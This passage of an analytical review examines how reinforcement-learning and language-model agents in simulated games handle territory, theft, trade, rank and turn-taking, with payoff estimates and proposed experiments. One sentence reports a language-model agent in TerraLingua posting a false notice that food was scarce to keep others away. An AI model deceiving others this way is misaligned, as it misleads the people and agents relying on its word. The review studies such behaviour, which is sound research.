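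The port's values match those in the 2022 report wherever both give one, but the port is a copy and so only second-hand evidence of what DeepMind's own code does. The freeze after the first hit has some independent support, since a description of Inside Out in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also includes zaps that immobilise the target for a set number of steps.

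Agapiou and colleagues count the 25-step delay from the last coat of paint, so an agent that paints over a rival's wall also has to wait before earning from it. Two neighbours who keep painting over each other before the paint dries earn nothing from the wall. The written rules don't specify what happens when an owner repaints its own dry wall. In the port, an agent claims a wall by facing it with the brush. If repainting a wall the same colour restarted the count, an agent that kept facing its wall to guard it would never earn anything from it, so the count probably restarts only when the colour changes.

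### What a wall is worth

Neither Melting Pot paper calculates how these rules should affect an agent's choices. The figures below are estimates from the published rules, not results from trained agents. They use a discount factor of 0.99, as did all the baseline agents in both releases.

A wall that is producing reward yields 0.01 per step on average, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its value is 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.0. A newly painted wall yields the same rewards after a delay of D steps, so its value is 0.99^D, which is 0.37 with the 100-step delay and 0.78 with the 25-step delay. By shortening the delay, the designers more than doubled the value of a new claim without changing the value of an established one.

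These values are the same whether the wall was grey beforehand or already in a rival's colour, so the rules don't protect existing claims from being repainted. If agents leave each other's walls alone, it must be for a reason other than the reward rule, such as the owner's likely reaction or a convention they have learned.

A thief earns nothing if the owner repaints the wall before the thief's paint has dried. A thief that keeps a wall for T steps gets 0.99^D − 0.99^T, where D is the drying time in steps. If it keeps the wall for 100 steps, it gets 0.41 under the 25-step rule and nothing under the 100-step rule. In the 2021 games, an owner that passed each of its walls once every 100 steps could make theft worthless. Since 2022, it has had to pass each wall every 25 steps, so it can protect far fewer walls this way.

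Even a failed theft hurts the owner, because it must wait for the paint to dry even if it repaints the wall immediately. It loses 0.63 reward with the long delay and 0.22 with the short one. The thief gains nothing, and two neighbours who expect such raids could both be better off if they kept to their own sides.

An agent also gives up less reward by raiding than it did in the orchard, where fighting took time away from harvesting. In Territory, an agent's walls continue to produce reward while it is away, so once it has painted everything within reach, it risks only what it already has by raiding. As the rules are written, a frozen player also continues to receive reward from its walls, so the freeze harms it only if the attacker uses the time to repaint those walls or to fire again.

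### When it pays to attack

An agent that removes its neighbour can claim all the neighbour's walls. Suppose two neighbours each hold n walls that already yield reward, each worth 1. A newly claimed wall is worth d, which is 0.37 with the 100-step delay and 0.78 with the 25-step delay. An agent that does not attack keeps walls worth n. An agent that attacks has walls worth (1 + d)n if it wins and nothing if it loses. Attacking therefore has the higher expected value when the probability of winning is greater than 1/(1 + d), which is 73% with the longer delay and 56% with the shorter one.

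When the neighbours hold different numbers of walls, the threshold moves considerably.

| Attacker's walls compared with its rival's | Chance of winning needed, 100-step delay | Chance of winning needed, 25-step delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as many | 85% | 72% |
| The same | 73% | 56% |
| Half as many | 58% | 39% |
| None | any | any |

In a contest between equals, the loser gives up walls that produce reward and are worth 1.0 each, while the winner gains new claims that are worth less. The loss is therefore larger than the prize, which is the Hawk-Dove condition for a stable possession convention. The orchard rarely met this condition, so the Territory games are a more promising place to look for agents that respect each other's claims.

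However, the condition depends on how equally the walls are divided. If each side is equally likely to win, an agent gains from attacking once it holds less than 37% as many walls as its neighbour under the 2021 rules, or less than 78% as many under the 2022 rules. Peace therefore requires a nearly equal division under the 2022 rules, which have the shorter delay. This is hard to achieve in Open, where the walls are uneven. In Rooms, agents start with a nearly equal division if the rooms are about the same size.

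#### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate assumes that the winner instantly repaints all of the loser's walls. If repainting delays each claim by 50 steps on average, the thresholds for equal holdings rise to 82% and 68%. If other neighbours take half the freed walls, the thresholds rise to 85% and 72%. Both corrections favour peace, and the second should matter most where many agents live close together.

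It also assumes that the end of the episode is far away. An episode in the 2021 release lasts 1,000 steps. With 100 steps left, a new claim under the 100-step delay will never produce any reward, so there is no reason to fight for walls. Under the 25-step delay, attacking an equal is still worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 61%. The agents would have to keep track of time to act on this, since the observations in the port contain only the picture and a signal that the beam is ready.

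Discounting makes agents more cautious. An agent that valued later rewards as much as immediate ones and had 500 steps left would expect 5 from each wall already producing reward, and 4 from each new claim under the 2021 rules or 4.75 under the 2022 rules. For a fight to be worthwhile, it would need a 56% chance of winning under the 2021 rules and only 51% under the 2022 rules. The benchmark scores agents on their undiscounted total reward, so agents that learn with a discount factor of 0.99 should be more peaceful than the scoring would justify.

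The weakest assumption is that the neighbour will not attack if left alone. Suppose two agents take turns to fire, each shot hits half the time, and neither runs away. When one hit removes a player, as under the 2021 rules, the agent that fires first wins 67% of the time. It needs 73% to justify attacking an equal, so it should leave a peaceful neighbour alone. But if the neighbour fires first, the agent wins only 33% of the time, so attacking becomes the better choice once it thinks the chance of an imminent attack is above about 16%. Two agents that both prefer peace could therefore end up fighting because each thinks the other might attack.

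When two hits are needed, the agent that fires first wins the same duel only 59% of the time, because the other has more chance to reply. But with the 25-step delay, it needs only a 56% chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile, so it should attack even a peaceful neighbour. Overall, the 2022 changes probably made aggression more attractive, although the two-hit rule alone discourages it. If the freeze lasts long enough for the attacker to land an easy second shot, the first hit is decisive again and the attacker's chance of winning returns to 67%, which makes aggression more attractive still.

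### How one invasion could spread

Both Melting Pot papers explain why peace in Rooms might collapse. A peaceful division is easy from the start, since each agent only has to paint its own room. The designers argue that an agent that shoots through a wall into the next room has a chance of a large reward but may also set off a wider conflict. Once it has left its own room, it becomes rational for a neighbour to invade the empty space. That leaves the neighbour's room undefended, which tempts another agent. The fighting also destroys walls, which no agent can use again. The designers make this argument in describing the game, without measurements of how often such a chain occurs.

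By the estimates above, the initial invasion doesn't look very attractive. At equal holdings, the invader needs a 73% or 56% chance of winning to benefit on average, depending on the release. If each room has 20 walls and the invader destroys one of its own to get through, the thresholds rise only to 76% and 58%. An invader might have such odds if it surprises its neighbour, or it might misjudge its chances, since learning agents try many bad actions before they find good ones. The 2022 rules make both kinds of invasion more likely because they leave less room for error.

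A neighbour that joins in faces a much easier choice, because it enters an empty room and may not have to fight. Suppose it has n walls yielding reward at home and can paint another n in the empty room, but loses all its home walls with probability q while away. Staying is worth n and going is worth (1 − q)n + dn, so going is better whenever q is smaller than d, which is 37% under the 2021 rules and 78% under the 2022 rules. This supports the designers' argument that an empty room is a strong temptation, especially with the shorter delay.

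The argument is weaker if the absent owner soon comes back, because it can repaint its walls before the newcomer's paint has dried, and the newcomer then gains nothing from leaving home. Under the 2021 rules, the newcomer earns nothing unless the owner stays away for more than 100 steps. Since 2022, 25 steps have been enough. The rooms are small and close together, so 100 steps gives an invader plenty of time to check on its own room. The chain the designers describe should therefore have been harder to start in the original game than in the current one.

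A player's removal gives its neighbours more reason to expand than its absence does, because all its walls turn grey, nobody will come back to defend them, and any neighbour can claim them without a fight. Agapiou and colleagues point out that whoever takes over a passive neighbour's room is likely to have more territory than it can easily defend, which may tempt others to invade. The table of thresholds supports this, since an agent that has doubled its holdings faces neighbours with half as many walls, and they need only a 58% or 39% chance of winning to justify an attack. The agent also has twice as many walls to patrol.

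The designers' spiral is plausible, but it may stop, based on the same numbers. As more agents roam, the chance grows that someone takes an agent's room while it is out. Once that chance passes 37% under the 2021 rules, or 78% under the 2022 rules, an agent does better to stay home and guard its walls. The spiral should therefore go further under the 2022 rules.

The group's average reward would be a poor way to detect such a spiral. A wall yields the same reward whoever owns it, so in a conquest the group loses only the reward it misses while waiting for new paint to take effect and the reward from any walls that agents destroy. If one agent removed all the others and kept all their walls painted, the group's total reward would eventually be the same as if everyone had stayed at peace. To find out what happened, researchers would have to look at how the reward was divided and how many players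 survived.

### What the paint shows and what it hides

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* lists property among the concepts that the Territory games involve, though only as a rough guide. The paint gives agents a public sign of whose wall it is, which is one thing that property requires. It also shows roughly how long a claim has stood, because a brightly painted wall has gone at least 25 steps without a rival painting over it. The plus sign in the 2021 games was better evidence of settled possession, because it took 100 steps to appear.

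The paint doesn't show who claimed a wall first. If the red agent paints over a blue wall and the blue agent doesn't respond within 25 steps, the wall turns bright red and looks exactly like one the red agent has held since the start of the episode. An agent that leaves all walls in other colours alone would then respect the red agent's claim as much as it had respected the blue agent's. This rule could still work as a possession convention, but it would protect the current holder, even one that took the wall by force or stealth.

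To respect the first claim instead, an agent would have to remember it. Unlike the 2017 agents, the Melting Pot baseline agents have recurrent networks, which give them some memory, so in principle one could remember that a red wall used to be blue. But it would need to have seen the wall while it was blue, and with an 11-by-11 window it will miss much of what happens on the map. Training may also be an obstacle, because Agapiou and colleagues split each episode into 100-step sequences for learning. This makes it hard for an agent to learn that something it saw 300 steps ago is useful now.

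Colours also let agents recognise each other, but probably only within an episode. In both releases, the researchers shuffled the agents among the player positions between training episodes. If the colour belongs to the position, the agent that plays red in one episode may play blue in the next, so an agent can't learn over many episodes that red is dangerous. This helps anyone studying whether agents respect each other's territory, because it rules out borders that depend on a particular colour's reputation. Shuffling also makes each agent learn to play from every position, which removes part of the problem that one agent may simply have become the aggressive one.

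In Rooms, each agent starts in its own room, so its starting position indicates which walls are its own before it has painted any. A rival that breaks in later can see the paint and may also recognise the room's layout. If the rival turns back, researchers can't tell whether it is responding to the colour, the room or the agent inside.

Researchers could separate these explanations by recolouring one of the blue agent's walls bright red mid-episode, while the red agent is far away. If the other agents had been leaving the wall alone because of its position, they should continue to do so. If agents respond to the paint, the red agent should now treat the wall as its own, and the blue agent should hesitate to take it back. If the blue agent immediately repaints the wall but leaves other red walls alone, it is probably relying on its memory of having owned it.

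Grey, unpainted walls may also indicate whether agents respect each other's claims. The port's documentation mentions a possible bad outcome in which everyone paints a small, safe corner and the more valuable walls between them stay grey. Agents that respected each other's claims would have little reason to leave good walls grey, because whoever painted one first could expect to keep it. If two agents leave a strip of grey walls between their territories, within easy reach of both, they more likely fear each other.

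## Theft and exchange of goods that agents gather

An orchard or a painted wall stays in place, so an agent has to return to defend it, but agents can carry picked food away. In many simulations, carried food is completely safe because the programmers gave agents no action for taking it from one another. Agents in these games may therefore keep their goods because of the rules rather than force or respect.

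### The idea of tolerated theft

Animals and people who carry food risk having it taken, and they often let others have some of it. In 1987 the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones called this tolerated theft. A holder gives up food that a latecomer values more, because defending it would do the holder more harm than losing it. Jaeggi and Gurven (2018), in *Food-Sharing Models*, explain the idea with the Hawk-Dove game. If the holder values the food more, the holder should fight and the latecomer should yield, which looks like respect for ownership, but the roles reverse and the food changes hands if the latecomer values it more.

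In one example, Ache foragers in Paraguay hunt a peccary, a pig-like animal. Each extra kilogram of meat is worth less to a person who already has a lot. A hunter with the whole animal loses 102 kilocalories of subjective value by giving up one kilogram, while somebody with no meat gains 6,172 by getting it. Even with only 6 kilograms left, the hunter loses just 1,378 by giving up another. A hungry latecomer therefore has much more reason to fight for a share than the hunter has to resist. Blurton Jones expected this tolerated theft mostly where food comes in large, rare packages. *A marginal model of tolerated theft* instead predicts that it happens most often with packages of intermediate size, and that people divide them unequally more often than equally.

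Jaeggi and Gurven stress that food can change hands through tolerated theft without any visible conflict. This makes tolerated theft hard to distinguish from cases where the holder is indifferent because it has more food than it can use, or wants to keep the food but can't. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* counts a transfer as sharing only if the holder could have kept the food, which rules out inability. Ruling out indifference also requires checking whether the holder still gives food away when nobody is pressing it.

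### Trading beside a campfire

Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put four agents in a grid world called the Trading Game. Fruit grows in the two left corners and greens in the two right corners, with five units in each patch. At every step, an agent automatically eats 0.1 units of each food it carries. It earns a reward of 1 if it eats both foods and 0.1 if it eats only one. It also earns a reward for collecting each newly grown unit, but nothing for picking up food that an agent has put down, because agents could otherwise earn endless rewards by dropping and collecting the same food.

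An episode lasts 180 steps, with days and nights of 24 steps each. New food appears each morning, and one day is long enough to empty one patch. At night, an agent in the dark loses up to 10 reward per step, and only a three-by-three area around a campfire is fully safe. An agent that wants both foods must therefore stay out after dark or get one of them from another agent.

An agent has nine actions. It can move in four directions, stand still, pick up all the fruit or all the greens on its square, or put down half a unit of either. Agents have no beam and cannot take food that another agent is carrying, but food on the ground goes to whoever picks it up first. Each agent sees a seven-by-seven area and can tell which agent is which and how much each one carries. Each has its own network with a memory and learns with PPO at a discount factor of 0.99.

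After about 10,000 training iterations, the agents had learned to forage by day and wait by the fire at night, but they did not begin to trade until about 45,000 iterations later. In four of the five trials, they split into two pairs, and trade settled at about nine units of fruit and nine of greens over three nights, or 1.5 units of each food per pair per night. Garbus and Pollack consider this close to the practical maximum, because agents eat some of their food on the walk back to the fire.

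The partners stand on neighbouring squares. Each puts down half a unit, then they swap places and collect what the other left. Meeting on one square would be simpler, but the distance gives an agent time to take its food back if the other cheats. To test this explanation, the researchers took control of one partner at a time and made it cheat. It either grabbed the other's food without putting anything down, or put food down and took it back once the other had put food down too. In every pair, the other agent recovered its food.

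An agent that loses half a unit of food gives up only about 0.5 in reward. Garbus and Pollack put the gain from an exchange at about 4.5, although it is nearer 4 after subtracting the 0.1 per step that the agent would have earned anyway. The agents' strict defence of their food is surprising when the loss is so small. A plausible explanation is that an agent that gave food away for nothing would leave its partner with no reason to give anything in return.

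The agents were much worse at protecting food from outsiders. When the researchers steered an agent from one pair into the other pair's trade, it took at least one item from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the thief. Others refused to start trading while an outsider stood next to them, or stopped after the first loss. Because the researchers controlled the thieves, the experiment shows that agents often fail to guard food on the ground, but not how often trained agents would steal it.

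### Does Pink tolerate theft?

In the fifth trial the agents spread unevenly over the patches. The agent called Purple gathered both foods alone, Blue and Orange shared a fruit patch, and Pink had a patch of greens to itself. At the fire, Pink put down some greens and walked towards Blue. Orange went to collect the greens, which left Pink and Blue free to trade. This happened in every test run of the fully trained agents. Garbus and Pollack call it the closest match to tolerated theft. They saw such behaviour again in three of ten further trials in which one food was more plentiful than the other, for a total of 4 of the 15 trials with the heavy night penalty. They identified it by watching the agents and do not report how much food changed hands.

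The researchers then took control of Pink and stopped it from leaving greens for Orange. Orange began to obstruct the trade between Pink and Blue. It stood on the squares they needed, and when Blue put down a fruit for Pink, Orange moved onto that square, where it could collect the fruit first. This is evidence that Pink's gift affects what Orange does, but it is weakened by the fact that the researchers also had to steer Pink through the trade. Normally Pink approaches Blue only after making its offering, so Orange was reacting to a situation it had rarely or never met in training.

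The greens were worth more to Orange than to Pink. Orange had fruit but no greens, so half a unit of greens let it eat both foods for five steps and earn about 4.5 more, while Pink lost about 0.5. Nobody can take carried food, so Pink could have kept the greens without effort. The gift therefore can't be explained by an inability to defend them, or by the usual reason for tolerated theft, that defending food takes more effort than it is worth.

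Pink couldn't defend its trade with Blue. Garbus and Pollack recognise this and treat the lost chance to trade as the cost of defence. The behaviour better fits a model that Stevens and Cushman (2004) describe, in which the owner controls the food but gives up part of it because a beggar's harassment is costly. On the estimates above, a gift worth 0.5 recovers its value if it saves one exchange in eight. *Effects of food type and abundance on begging and sharing* reports a similar pattern in captive otters, which gave some of their food to relatives that begged and disturbed them while they ate.

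The otter study *Effects of food type and abundance on begging and sharing* suggests measuring the relative costs of begging and sharing, and varying how easily an owner can monopolise the food. Researchers could do the latter in the Trading Game by changing how easily Orange can get in the way.

The experiment doesn't fully rule out indifference. Agents in this game sometimes put down food that they will never eat, because hoarding it earns nothing, and in the same run Purple put down greens for no apparent reason. Pink had more greens than any other agent, so it might have learned to drop some whether or not Orange was there. Keeping Orange away from the fire would settle this, but Garbus and Pollack don't report doing so. They did keep agents away from the fire in another experiment, to see whether the remaining agents would trade with somebody else's partner. Some of the new pairs traded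 nearly as much as usual and many traded nothing, so exchange depended heavily on the partner.

### Barter when nobody can steal

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) studied trade in a game called Fruit Market, where the standard rules make theft impossible. Ten players, drawn from a population of 16 agents, share a map of apple and banana trees. Half are apple farmers, who harvest a ripe apple tree immediately but have only a 5% chance per step of harvesting a banana tree. They earn 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana farmers have the opposite skills and rewards. Each harvest yields two fruits, and the tree needs 50 steps to recover.

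To trade, a player chooses one of 18 offers, such as one apple for two bananas, with at most three of either fruit. Players within four squares can see the offer. If two nearby players make compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit in a single step, so neither can take the other's fruit and leave. Anyone can pick from the trees, but the rules make picked fruit the private property of the player who picked it. The study therefore shows how agents trade when their possessions are secure.

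The agents quickly learned to trade. They mostly produced the fruit they were good at producing and ate the fruit they preferred. When apple and banana trees were equally common, the main exchange moved from one apple for one banana to two for two, then briefly to three apples for two bananas, and finally to three for three. When apple trees were twice as common, the agents settled on three apples for two bananas.

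Johanson and colleagues then varied the number of each kind of tree from a fifth to five times the usual level, training a new population for each setting. Apples became more expensive when apple trees were rarer or banana trees were more common, and cheaper when apple trees were more common. Both sides gain at every price the game allows, since even an apple farmer who gives three apples for one banana gives up 3 reward and gains 8. The rules therefore didn't force these price changes, and competition among the agents must have moved the price within the allowed range.

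Other responses fitted economic theory less well. Production hardly changed with price, probably because the only penalty for working was a small one for moving and crossing water. When the researchers changed the reward for eating apples, the price moved but apple production stayed nearly the same. When they raised that reward only for banana farmers, the main buyers of apples, neither price nor production changed much. The researchers trained one population per setting, so a single unexpected result could be due to chance, but production responded weakly in many settings.

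Secure possession made trade possible, but prices also depended on how the agents were allowed to trade. In one variant, agents could accept the best nearby offer directly. In all 14 settings tested, one type of farmer ended up making all the offers and the other type accepted them, and the price favoured the type that made the offers.

### Giving when others can take

Johanson and colleagues also replaced the offers with simpler actions. In one version, players could drop a fruit on the ground, and in another they could hand one to the nearest player. In both, the other player could keep the fruit without giving anything in return. The agents tried these actions briefly, then almost entirely stopped using them. They kept the fruit they gathered, so others had no chance to steal it.

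Agents may fail to learn to trade by dropping goods mainly because trade is hard to discover, rather than because of the risk of theft. Johanson and colleagues point out that an agent that has just dropped a fruit can usually do best in the short term by picking it up and eating it. To discover trade, it has to leave the fruit on the ground while a nearby agent happens to drop the right fruit. The learning algorithm also matters. Agents trained with an older algorithm, A2C, never learned to trade even when the environment swapped goods automatically, and half of them never did better than an agent that stands still and eats nothing.

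The agents in the Trading Game overcame the same problem, and the campfire is a more likely explanation than the stakes. It brings the same four agents together every night with nothing else to do, while the players in Fruit Market change between episodes and roam a large map. The stakes don't seem to differ enough to explain the result. An apple farmer that gives up an apple risks 1 reward for a net gain of 7, while an agent in the Trading Game risks 0.5 for a net gain of about 4.

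Garbus and Pollack tested the effect of the campfire by lowering the night penalty from 10 to 3 or to 0, with five trials of each. At 3, agents stayed out after dark to gather both foods themselves. They traded less, earned less in total and even lost more reward to the darkness than at 10. At 0, agents exchanged slightly more food than at 3, but mostly by dropping their surplus and getting nothing back. They did not develop regular trade in ten days of training.

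| Version of the game | Can an agent keep goods without paying? | What agents did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit Market, automatic swap | No | Traded regularly |
| Fruit Market, dropping or handing over | Yes | Kept their goods |
| Trading Game, night penalty 10 | Yes | Traded in pairs and took back unpaid food |
| Trading Game, night penalty 3 | Yes | Gathered both foods and traded less |
| Trading Game, no night penalty | Yes | Dropped surplus food, with little return |

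Agents can take goods without paying in four of these versions, and they traded regularly in only one. The night penalty keeps agents together and also makes gathering both foods alone less rewarding, so the results can't show how much of the effect comes from repeated meetings. Dropping unwanted food also helped trade begin. On the maps where one food was more plentiful, agents first gave it away, and those with the scarcer food later began to offer some in return. The exchange rate eventually came close to one for one, although the plentiful food was 50% more common.

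No version of either game lets an agent take what another is carrying, so possession of carried goods is built into both. The Trading Game can therefore only show how agents protect goods during an exchange. They watch their partners and take back food if they get nothing in return, rather than relying on others to leave it alone.

### Games that allow agents to take goods

Some later games do let agents steal. In *Emergence World* (2026), language-model agents earn credits by contributing to a simulated city and have a tool for stealing them from each other. The designers included the tool to see whether agents would use it and how the victims would respond. This allows a more direct test of respect for possessions than either trading game. But the agents also live under a written constitution, and language models have learned about theft from human writing, so if they don't steal, it will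 be hard to tell whether they learned this from living together. Garbus and Pollack raise the same general concern about using language models to study how social behaviour first arises.

Agents may guard resources even when they are plentiful. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents shared energy under all conditions, but the researchers recorded the most aggression and territorial behaviour when food was abundant. This seems to conflict with the simplest version of tolerated theft, in which a holder with a surplus should be less inclined to defend it. However, the average scores were low, at 0.093 for aggression and 0.055 for territoriality, and they don't show what the agents were defending. Agents can also keep others away from food without force by giving false warnings. One agent put up a notice that food was scarce in the south, which the researchers class as deception.

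*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) studies food before anyone has gathered it. The agents learn to water plants and forage less. Farming is vulnerable to cheaters in larger populations, but the researchers find that the agents' continued learning can protect cooperative groups. An agent that waters a plant doesn't yet carry the food, so the built-in security of carried goods doesn't protect the result of its work.

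Agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) can share with or attack each other. In a test with up to 60 agents and two energy-rich patches, agents using GPT-4.1-mini settled once they had plenty of energy, while those using GPT-4o kept exploring. Staying on a rich patch can therefore depend on the model, and it is not evidence of a claim unless the agents also keep others out. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses reinforcement learners that can get, eat and pass food. Food changes hands only when the holder passes it, so generosity can be observed in this game but tolerated theft cannot.

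In *High-fidelity social learning via shared episodic memories enhances collaborative foraging* (2024), reinforcement learners can take fruit directly from each other. Four agents carry four fruits to a nest and earn a reward of 1 for each fruit they deposit, and they can see what a neighbour is carrying. These rules would suit a direct test of tolerated theft, though the study is about shared memories and group foraging. Researchers could let carriers resist theft in return for a reward penalty, then vary the penalty and the fruit's value to each agent. A carrier that tolerates theft should resist when the fruit's value exceeds the penalty and let go otherwise. An indifferent carrier would let go in both cases, and one that can't defend itself would lose the fruit even when it resisted.

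## Rank, shared signals and punishment as other ways to settle access

Two agents that want the same food can avoid a fight if both see some difference between them and let it decide who yields. In the Bourgeois rule, the difference is who got there first. Other differences would also work, and learning agents have learned to use several. An agent that keeps off a neighbour's patch may therefore be following one of these other cues rather than respecting the neighbour's claim.

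### Yielding to a particular opponent

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) looked for dominance hierarchies in groups of six agents playing Chicken, a close relative of the Hawk-Dove game. In every episode, the program pairs the agents at random for one round. Each agent observes only its opponent's ID number. Two doves get 0 each, and two hawks get −10 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets −2. Each agent has its own network, trained with PPO against only the other five.

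If agents could not tell their opponents apart and all behaved alike, each would play hawk in 5 of 13 games and lose 0.77 per game on average. When the same agent in a pair always yields, the two average a gain of 1.5 per game, so agents have a strong reason to settle who gives way.

An agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent is the share of their games in which it plays hawk. Rachum and colleagues say that one agent dominates another if its aggressiveness towards the other exceeds the other's towards it by more than 0.55. Six agents make 15 pairs, and either agent in a pair can dominate, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible hierarchies.

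The 300 trained groups settled on 248 different hierarchies, and the most common ones appeared in only three groups each. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a coin toss had decided each pair's relationship, about 98% of the groups would have had a cycle, because only 720 of the possible hierarchies have none. So the relationships must influence each other, probably because each agent uses a single network against all its opponents. Success as a hawk against some would then make it more likely to play hawk against the rest.

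Which agent ranked first seems to have been pure chance. If each of the 300 groups had drawn one of the 720 possible linear rankings at random, they would have produced about 245 different rankings, close to the number that appeared.

The payoffs imply very different earnings for each position in a straight ranking:

| Opponents the agent dominates | Average payoff per game |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.0 |
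| 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −2.0 |

The lowest-ranked agent does worse than it would if agents didn't recognise each other, but it has no reason to switch to hawk against a hawk, because it would then lose 10 instead of 2. The agents also can't leave the game. An ownership rule would give everyone 1.5 on average if the roles were assigned at random, but agents in this game never learn who was there first.

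To check whether yielding depended on the opponent's identity, the researchers replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a share of games, which they varied from none to all in steps of a tenth. They trained ten groups at each level. The gap in aggressiveness within pairs was larger when the number was more reliable, which is good evidence that agents were responding to particular opponents. Stability alone would not show this, because a group can be stable without any recognition. With these payoffs, for example, no agent would have a reason to change in a group where two always play hawk and four always play dove.

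Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents with groups of hens and mice. In groups of twelve agents, as among male mice, cycles were least common at the top and bottom of the ranking. The researchers chose the learning rate that gave the closest match with the mice, so the comparison shows that the game can reproduce the pattern but not that it predicts it. In preliminary runs at higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while, then moved to another.

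### Passing a ranking on

The same study tested whether a ranking can outlast the agents that formed it. The researchers trained ten groups until their rankings settled, then moved up to four of the experienced agents into a new group and filled the other places with untrained ones. Each newcomer took over the number of an agent left behind. After training the newcomers, the researchers compared the ranking among them with the ranking among the agents whose numbers they had taken.

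With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%, compared with 50% by chance. The newcomers probably learned their places indirectly, from how the experienced agents played against them. An experienced agent plays hawk against agents with numbers it used to dominate and dove against agents with numbers that used to dominate it. A newcomer with a low-ranking number therefore faces hawk from both experienced agents, learns to yield, and may keep yielding to other newcomers. This can set the order between two newcomers only if an experienced agent ranks between them, which is true of half the pairs on average. If the other half were random, about 75% of the relationships would match, so this mechanism could explain most of the result.

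In effect, rank was attached to the number. This is closer to a convention than to strength, because a newcomer inherited a position it had never fought for. However, the newcomers had a long training period in which to learn it. A test with unfamiliar partners, as in Melting Pot, would put agents together without further learning.

In a territory game, rank could easily be mistaken for respect for territory. If Blue outranks Red, Red will stay out of Blue's patch. Swapping the roles would reveal the difference, because if rank is the cause, Blue will enter Red's patch. Rank can't explain much in the 2017 orchard, where all rivals looked the same, but it might in the Trading Game, where agents could tell each other apart.

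Researchers could also test arrival order against rank by telling both players in each game of Chicken which of them arrived first, then seeing whether the agents use this information or keep yielding by rank. Arrival order has the advantage that an agent can learn about it from all its games, not just those against one opponent.

### Taking turns by a clock

Rank gives the same agents priority every time. Agents can also share a resource by using it at different times, if they have a way to know whose turn it is. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) tests this in a simulated fishery with 2 to 64 agents. At every step, each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1. The same effort catches more when there are more fish, and the fish that remain reproduce. An agent observes its own last effort and reward but not the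 size of the stock or what the others do.

Each agent also sees a counter that goes up by one at every step and then starts again. The counter begins at a random value in each episode and is unrelated to the fish. In the comparison groups it never changes, so the agents get no information from it. An episode ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the fish run out.

Scarcity depends on a multiplier. If it is above 1, the stock survives even when all agents always fish at full effort. If it is below about 0.63, full effort by all agents would empty the fishery in one step. Each figure in the table is an average over eight trials, and welfare is the total reward of all agents.

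| Agents | Stock multiplier | Steps before the end, without and with the signal | Welfare, without and with the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.4 | 11 → 491 | 5 → 160 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 6 → 474 | 6 → 130 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 500 → 496 | 176 → 158 |
| 32 | 0.7 | 71 → 500 | 34 → 197 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 53 → 500 | 101 → 1,517 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 500 → 500 | 297 → 5,351 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 500 → 500 | 1,046 → 1,051 |

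On average, the signal widened the range of scarcity in which the fish lasted by 46%. Danassis and colleagues also report an average welfare gain of 258% for groups of 8 to 64 agents. Four of the 44 settings supply about three quarters of that average, so the median gain of about 19% better reflects the typical effect. The signal helps greatly where it prevents the fishery from collapsing, or where a large group would otherwise keep the stock very low, but it hardly matters where fish are plentiful.

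#### The access patterns

In one trial with four agents and a signal that could take four values, agents 1 and 3 fished on the first and third values, and agents 2 and 4 fished on the second and fourth. Without a signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. In another trial, two agents with a three-value signal took turns fishing on the first two values and both rested on the third, which gave the fish time to recover.

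Turn-taking is clearest with four agents, but there the shared signal raised welfare by only 4%, which could be chance. Four agents can evidently avoid overfishing if each fishes a little less. This gets harder in larger groups, because many independent learners are changing their behaviour at once and none can see the others.

In larger groups, the researchers sorted agents by effort at the scarcest level at which the fish lasted. With the signal, 28% to 44% of agents were fishing hard at any one time and 38% to 61% were nearly idle. Without it, most agents in groups of 8 and 16 fished at moderate effort, and all agents in groups of 32 and 64 fished hard. The results for groups of 32 and 64 exaggerate the effect of the signal. Groups of 32 lasted the full 500 steps at a multiplier of 0.7 with the signal, but without it they did so only once the multiplier reached 1, where full effort by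 everyone does little harm.

The length of the cycle didn't need to match the number of agents. For 32 agents, cycles of 16 to 48 values all raised welfare by more than 250% on average at three levels of scarcity. The learning algorithm mattered more. These gains came with PPO, but with DDPG the fish ran out with or without the signal.

#### Fairness and enforcement

Danassis and colleagues measured fairness in the fishery with the Jain index, (Σxₙ)²/(N Σxₙ²), where xₙ is what agent n receives. The index equals 1 if all agents receive the same amount and 1/N if one agent takes everything. It was above 0.97 in every setting, with or without the signal. But in Perolat and colleagues' walled orchards, agents' shares became less equal as exclusion became easier. Agents that take turns by a clock have no best position to capture, which probably explains much of the difference.

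Also, no agent enforces the turns. An agent that fishes out of turn keeps its whole extra catch, while everyone shares the damage to the stock. The others can't see who did it or punish it, whereas under an ownership rule an intruder risks a fight with the owner. It's therefore unclear how long the turns would last if the agents went on learning. The researchers stopped training early once 200 episodes in a row had lasted nearly to the end and rewards had stopped changing much, so they could have missed a slow return to fishing at every step. A stricter test would retrain one agent while keeping the others' policies fixed, and see whether it learned to fish out of turn.

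### Agreeing on one crop

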